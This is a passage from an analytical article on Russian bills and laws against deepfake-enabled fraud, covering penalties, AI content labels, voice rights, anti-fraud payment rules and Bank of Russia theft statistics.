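The LDPR bill would remove this cap in deepfake cases, so a fraudster would have less reason to return the money. The Supreme Court's approach would keep the cap.

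The best argument for a heavier penalty is that a cloned voice defeats a precaution sensible people take. It also harms the person whose voice the criminal copied. But I expect a heavier penalty to deter little fraud, because the police are more likely to catch a courier than the person who made the fake, and the courier may know nothing about the fake.

Either rule would also be difficult to apply because a prosecutor would have to prove that AI generated the voice or face, which ordinary fraud does not require. Live calls usually leave no recording, so the heavier penalty would be hardest to apply to the live avatars that Filippov considers most dangerous.

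If lawmakers want a special penalty, the Supreme Court's version seems better. It would apply where the fake helped take the money, and it could make a difference in small cases without discouraging repayment in large ones.

### Where the bills stand

Rossiyskaya Gazeta suggested in July that the LDPR amendment might take effect as early as September, but there is no sign that it did. In late September, Senator Artem Sheykin said in a discussion of slander reported by Parlamentskaya Gazeta that lawmakers still needed to define precisely when AI would count against a defendant. Vedomosti reported that another bill, which would toughen criminal liability for crimes involving AI and deepfakes, reached the Duma on 12 August.

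| Proposal | Latest known stage, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes as an aggravating circumstance | Introduced in July |
| Any use of communication technology or AI as an aggravating circumstance | Investigative Committee draft, July |
| Tougher liability for crimes with AI and deepfakes | Introduced in August |
| Civil-law protection of the voice | Bill from 2024, apparently not passed |
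| Voluntary labels on AI content | Passed in July, available from March 2027 |
| Mandatory labels, earlier bill | Rejected in June |
| Mandatory labels, Communist Party bill | Introduced in August |
| First anti-fraud package | Law since 2025 |
| Second anti-fraud package | Signed, taking effect in stages until January 2028 |
| Third anti-fraud package | Draft published in September |

### A legal definition

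Filippov made three proposals in his June speech, Zvezda reported. The first was to define the deepfake in civil law. He said the definition should treat it as just a technology, which becomes a deepfake in the negative sense when someone uses it unlawfully.

The aim is sensible, since film studios and advertisers have legitimate uses for the same software. But the wording could cause trouble, because a forensic examiner may be able to tell whether software generated a voice but not whether its use was lawful. If the term covered only unlawful uses, nobody could say for certain that a clip was a deepfake until a court had ruled. It would be simpler to define deepfakes by how people make them and leave the question of which uses are illegal to other laws.

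The Zeya police can already prove fraud without showing that the voice was fake, so a definition would not have helped them much with that. It could help the ministry count cases consistently, and it would partly answer the government's objection to the LDPR bill. The friends who sent money would gain very little, because they already have a claim against whoever took it and their problem is finding that person.

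### Labels on fake and genuine content

Filippov's second proposal was to require labels on both synthetic and real content, including documents. The Duma had rejected a bill on mandatory AI labels that same month because deputies thought it would be hard to implement, according to the trade site Sostav.

On 8 July the Duma passed a voluntary version as part of a broader AI law. Anyone who uses a large AI model to make audio or visual material may add a warning, in a format agreed with the model's provider. Sites and apps with more than 500,000 daily users must let people put the warning on their personal pages, RIA Novosti reported.

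This would not have affected any of the frauds described earlier. A fraudster has no reason to add a warning. The platforms' duty concerns personal pages, but the Zeya thieves used private messages and the Moscow pensioner was deceived on a video call. Many voice-cloning programs may also be too small to count as "large" models.

Supporters of mandatory labels have kept proposing them. A Communist Party bill from August would require companies that provide access to large models to label the output, RIA Novosti reported. The government would set the label's format, according to Sostav. A working group of the presidential council on civil legislation drafted a proposal that would put the duty on users instead. The draft did not settle the penalty for omitting the label, and experts doubted that it would work against deepfakes, CNews reported. In late November, the Communist deputy Alexander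 Ivachev was still calling for mandatory labels in an interview with Life.ru.

Putting the labelling duty on companies is better than relying on users, because a fraudster who used a mainstream service would get a labelled fake by default. The fraudster could still switch to a program that adds no label, or try to remove the label. Lawyers from Kutafin University have proposed both visible and machine-readable labels, with administrative penalties for removing or forging them. Such penalties might deter an advertiser, but they are unlikely to deter someone already risking ten years in prison for fraud.

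Labels can also do harm if people assume that anything without one is genuine. A mother who is used to seeing warnings on AI videos might be more likely to trust an unlabelled deepfake of her son.

Labelling genuine content is more promising because honest people have a reason to cooperate. For example, a phone could add a digital signature to each voice message its owner records. In Zeya, messages that the thieves sent from another device would have lacked the signature of the woman's phone. But a missing signature would mean little until nearly everyone used signatures, and a signed video could still show a screen playing a fake. Anton Gorelkin, a senior Duma deputy on information policy, said in May that the Duma was leaning towards labelling genuine material but would first need a way to verify it.

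The second anti-fraud package includes a label for international phone calls, according to the State Duma. This label is more practical because the phone network handles the call, so it doesn't depend on the fraudster disclosing anything. It can't identify a fake voice, but it can warn a mother that a call supposedly from her son in the next town is coming from abroad.

### Protecting a person's face and voice

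Filippov also proposed protecting a person's "digital identity" in the same way as the physical person. The reports do not explain what this would involve. The Civil Code generally requires consent to publish or use someone's image but has no equivalent article for the voice. The Kutafin lawyers were still asking for legal protection of people's voices and digital likenesses in May.

Such a right would be useful against someone the victim can identify. The woman in Zeya could demand that a company stop offering a clone of her voice, or that a website remove one, without proving that anyone had lost money. It would help her much less against anonymous thieves, who have already ignored the law on fraud.

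Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to ban copying a voice or only using the copy to cause harm, since a cloned voice may sit on a computer without affecting anybody. A ban on copying would allow earlier action but could catch parody or a family's recording of a dead relative. Banning only harmful use would avoid that problem but would overlap with the existing law on fraud.

### The working group on deepfakes

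An interdepartmental working group called "Deepfake", led by Alexander Shoitov, a deputy digital minister, discusses these questions. At the group's open meeting on 13 May 2026, the Interior Ministry proposed detectors in messengers and smartphones and asked for a special procedure for removing fakes. It also wanted platforms to do the labelling instead of authors, which avoids relying on the fraudster's honesty.

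Gorelkin opposed putting the rules into Russia's main information law, which he considered overloaded. He said Russian platforms gave users no tools to label AI content or report fakes because they feared extra costs and unfair competition from foreign services. Shoitov concluded that every country was still looking for the right balance.

Ferenets's account of the meeting contains no joint decision, draft law or technical standard. The group may have done more in private, but its main public result so far is a list of positions, some of which conflict.

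### Stopping the payment

The Duma has been much more active on fraud in general, passing 18 laws against it since 2021 by its speaker's count, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. Many of these measures delay or block a payment, which helps even if the victim believes the fake.

Since July 2024 banks have had to hold a transfer for two days if the recipient's account is in the Bank of Russia's database of suspected fraudsters. A bank that ignores the database must refund the customer. The delay gives customers time to call the relative who supposedly asked for money, but the rule doesn't cover accounts that nobody has reported yet.

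In September 2025 Russia introduced cooling-off periods for many consumer loans. Lenders had to wait at least four hours before paying out between 50,000 and 200,000 roubles, and at least two days for larger sums. The delay helps people whom fraudsters persuade to borrow, but many microloans are too small for the rule to cover.

Since March 2025 people have also been able to use Gosuslugi to ban new loans in their own name. A lender that ignores the ban cannot demand repayment. The ban is especially useful against a thief with stolen documents or a fake face, because the lender should refuse the application however good the fake is. It offers less protection against a fraudster who can persuade the victim to lift it.

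The first anti-fraud package, from 2025, created the state "Antifraud" platform, which started work in March 2026. It lets government agencies, banks and phone companies exchange information about fraud attempts in real time, according to www1.ru. For example, if a phone company recognises a number that criminals use, a bank could look more closely at a transfer made just after a call from that number, whether or not the caller's voice was cloned.

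The Duma passed the second package on 9 June 2026, and the upper house approved it on 17 June, RAPSI reported. The package adds a "red button" on Gosuslugi for suspending remote payments. It also limits each person to 20 bank cards, which is meant to make it harder to recruit people whose accounts receive stolen money. Banks and phone companies that fail to take required anti-fraud measures will have to compensate victims, according to Open Systems, a technology publisher. The package takes effect in stages between September 2026 and January 2028, Regions.ru reported.

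The red button can help only once the victim becomes suspicious. In a fraud like the one against Arup, with 15 transfers over a week, it might save the later payments. If the victim sends a single loan to a supposed friend, the button would probably be too late.

Nikolai Zhuravlev, deputy speaker of the upper house, presented the third package in June as a response to public concern about deepfakes and hoped to pass it in the autumn, according to Vesti. The main measures in the draft that the digital ministry published on 30 September concern SIM cards, personal data and people who lend their accounts or phone numbers to fraudsters, Vesti reported. None is specifically about deepfakes, but they could still hinder deepfake fraud, because even a fraudster with a perfect fake needs a way to contact the victim and somewhere to send the money.

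The draft would also set a prison term of five to ten years for groups that lend out their bank accounts. The five-year minimum would equal the current maximum for many group frauds, which seems harsh if some members are teenagers who sold a card for a small fee. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said in September that the package might reach the Duma by the end of the year, according to the magazine Profile. The drafters expect the package to take effect in March 2028, Open Systems reported.

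### Are there any blind spots left?

On 23 September, Vadim Uvarov, head of information security at the Bank of Russia, told a banking forum that banks' anti-fraud systems had "practically" no blind spots left. Prime quoted the word "practically" but left it out of the headline. Uvarov also said that loan fraud's share of stolen money had fallen from 37% in 2024 to 18% in 2025.

The total amount stolen rose by 6.4% in 2025, to 29.3 billion roubles, according to the Bank of Russia. If Uvarov's percentages refer to the same totals, they imply the following amounts:

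| Billion roubles | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan fraud | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| Other thefts | 17.3 | 24.0 |
| Total | 27.5 | 29.3 |

Loan fraud roughly halved, which is a success. The new ban on loans may have contributed, but the cooling-off periods applied only in the last four months of the year. Other thefts rose by almost 40%, perhaps because some criminals switched from loans to savings.

The Bank also says banks stopped 134.2 million fraudulent transactions worth 13.9 trillion roubles in 2025. That is about 95,000 roubles for every person in Russia, so the total probably includes repeated attempts to make the same payment and perhaps some genuine transfers. It is not a good estimate of how much people would otherwise have lost.

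Uvarov's claim could be true in a narrow sense if the systems now examine nearly every kind of transaction. They can still examine a payment without recognising it as fraud, and customers reported 7.2 billion roubles stolen in the third quarter of 2026. Anatoly Aksakov, who chairs the Duma's financial market committee, told Parlamentskaya Gazeta in December that anti-fraud protection for the Faster Payments System was not yet as mature as that for cards. Thefts through the system came to 2.4 billion roubles in the third quarter, a third of the total. Banks recovered only about 4% of that money, compared with 10.5% for cards.

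Fraud involving cash is even harder to stop. Since September 2025, banks that see signs of fraud have had to limit cash machine withdrawals to 50,000 roubles a day for two days. The limit did not protect the Moscow pensioner, who may have withdrawn some of his money at bank counters. Once he had the cash at home, banks could not detect that he was handing it to a courier.
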